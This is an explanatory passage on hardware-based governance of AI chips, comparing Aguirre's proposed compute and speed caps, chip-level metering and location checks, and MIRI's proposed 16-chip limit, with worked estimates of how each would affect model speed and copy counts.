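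Counting operations is also a poor way to find fast copies. At the commercial setting, eight chips run 58 copies, and each chip does about 360 trillion operations per second. At the fastest setting, 48 chips run a single copy, and each does only about 2 trillion because one copy leaves them mostly idle. An inspector who saw only these counts would think the fast system was barely in use.

Aguirre lists two other functions that would affect speed more directly. One is a list of the other chips that a chip may connect to. If this limited groups to eight H100s, Llama 3 70B would reach 154 tokens per second by Erdil's simple formula, instead of the 235 possible with 26 chips. The owner could still run as many groups of eight as before. The limit would reduce top speed by about a third and block large training runs almost completely.

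The other function limits the speed of the model itself, and it is the only measure here aimed directly at how fast an AI system runs. Aguirre suggests enforcing the limit through the same connection lists or "by more sophisticated means", which he doesn't describe in detail. The chip would need to distinguish one copy of the model generating text quickly from many copies generating it slowly, which it can't do just by counting operations.

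A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor would monitor every instruction and all data going in or out, so it could enforce more detailed rules than a counter can.

### Security, privacy and cost

A chip that accepts remote commands gives attackers a new target. Someone who stole the governor's signing key could turn off a competitor's chips or approve unlimited use of their own. Aguirre suggests requiring signatures from several governors, so that one stolen key would not be enough. Location checks carry less of this risk because they don't need an off switch.

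Technical safeguards may not reassure foreign buyers about chips with an official US monitoring function, and they cannot fully reassure buyers who distrust the US government. Beijing was already worried about tampering with Nvidia's H200 chips, and official monitoring would give Chinese companies a stronger reason to choose Huawei.

Owners of existing chips might avoid new checks by reinstalling older internal software that lacks them. H100s appear to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges it probably not secure enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, finds that security features on the chip give the clearest view of how owners use it, but warns that insecure chips might need replacing. Replacing millions of accelerators would be very expensive during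 a shortage. A software check that smugglers can sometimes defeat could still be worth having, since it would raise their costs.

The effect on privacy depends on how much the chip reports. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that measures its distance from a landmark server and reports only that it is in a permitted area. Metering reveals more, because a competitor or a foreign government could use counts of operations and communication to tell when a company is training a new model. Aguirre would limit the reports to usage data, with no access to the model or its text, and let outsiders inspect the reporting software. He concedes that at the national level his scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", but considers this safer than governments taking over the most powerful AI systems.

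Location checks are cheap by industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a lower estimate of less than $1 million over several years for set-up and maintenance, although both draw on the same earlier study. Even $12.5 million a year is less than a tenth of the value of the chips in the Texas smuggling case, which was $160 million. Secure metering would cost more because it needs new hardware, and no one has yet shown that a tamper-proof version works at scale.

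### What a cap on running compute would limit

Aguirre proposes two hard limits. No AI output could depend on more than 10²⁷ operations in total, counting both training and running, and no AI system could run at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Developers would have to report systems above 10²⁵ operations in total or 10¹⁸ per second. When he wrote this in March 2025, he believed no one had trained a system with 10²⁷ operations or more.

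He expects these caps to prevent AI from "operating too quickly", but they would barely limit the speed of a single copy. A copy of Llama 3.1 405B does about 8.1 × 10¹¹ operations per token, two for each of its 405 billion weights. At that rate, the cap allows 123 million tokens per second in total, which the owner could split among any number of copies. If one copy could use it all, it would write a million times as fast as Erdil's fastest setting.

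The number of copies the cap allows depends on how officials measure the rate. Aguirre defines it as the operations used to produce an output, divided by the time since the previous output. For a model that runs steadily, he approximates this as the total speed of the chips running it. The approximation includes idle arithmetic units, which the definition excludes. The table applies both measures to Llama 3.1 405B, assuming that all copies count as one system and that an H100 does 10¹⁵ operations per second.

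| Limit (operations per second) | Tokens per second per copy | Copies, counting operations done | Copies, counting chip capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ (reporting) | 61 | 20,000 | 7,250 |
| 10¹⁸ (reporting) | 122 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 10²⁰ (cap) | 61 | 2 million | 725,000 |
| 10²⁰ (cap) | 122 | 1 million | 2,083 |

A cap on total computing capacity limits how many copies of an AI system an owner can run, but not how fast each copy runs. An owner who doubles each copy's speed can run only 2,083 copies instead of 725,000. Even if officials cut the cap to one two-thousandth of its proposed level, the owner could keep 48 H100s and run one copy at the full speed of 122 tokens per second.

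The caps would affect a large group of copies much more. If officials count capacity, a cap of 10²⁰ operations per second would allow about 100,000 H100s. Renting that many at $2 per hour each would cost about $1.75 billion a year, and the largest developers can afford many times that. Whether they would exceed the cap depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre uses the term for connected networks and software, which would clearly include copies that work together on one project, but less clearly copies that answer unrelated customers.

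The cap on total operations would also restrict such a group. Under Aguirre's accounting, when one AI output feeds into another, the later output's total includes the operations used to produce the earlier one, unless a person has significantly changed the earlier output in between. A system running at 10²⁰ operations per second without human input would therefore reach 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days. A single copy of Llama 3.1 405B running at its top speed would take roughly 300,000 years. In effect, the rule would require regular human involvement in any very large automated project, including AI research, but would not restrict individual copies.

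A cap on computing power has to specify how many bits each number in an operation has. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ operations per second with about 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s. A B200 does only a little over twice as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so he probably counted the B200's much faster 4-bit operations. The total processing performance (TPP) measure in US export rules avoids this problem because it accounts for the number of bits.

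Aguirre acknowledges that the limits would become harder to maintain. As chips improved, smaller groups of them would fall under the rules, and better algorithms would allow more capable systems within the cap. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a system that needed 10²⁷ operations would need only about 10²⁵ five years later.

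### A limit of sixteen chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, has drafted much stricter rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The ban would rule out new models on the scale of GPT-OSS-120B, which took about five times the limit to train. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence by other means.

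Under one proposal, a coalition would allow groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Coalition members would find existing chips through sales records, intelligence work, power use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips until the coalition had developed reliable monitoring on the chips themselves.

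The 16-chip limit allows 1/6,000 as much capacity as Aguirre's cap, but it barely affects the speed of a medium-sized model. By Erdil's simple formula, Llama 3 70B runs at 219 tokens per second on 16 H100s, 7% below its maximum. Two eight-chip servers could also run 116 copies of Llama 3.1 405B at 61 tokens per second each. Anyone who wanted thousands of copies would have to use a monitored facility, where the agreement would still allow existing models to run.

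Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would sacrifice some benefits of AI, end the US lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing sensitive information. They also see some risk that governments would abuse the powers it gives them, though less than on the current path. They argue that a 10% chance of human extinction would justify all of this, but many people who put the risk lower would not accept these drawbacks. They write that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

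The agreement would affect the fastest hardware more than ordinary GPUs. A Cerebras wafer does as much arithmetic as dozens of GPUs, so one wafer would probably exceed the 16-chip limit. Owners could then use wafers only under monitoring, but an approved model could still run on them at full speed.
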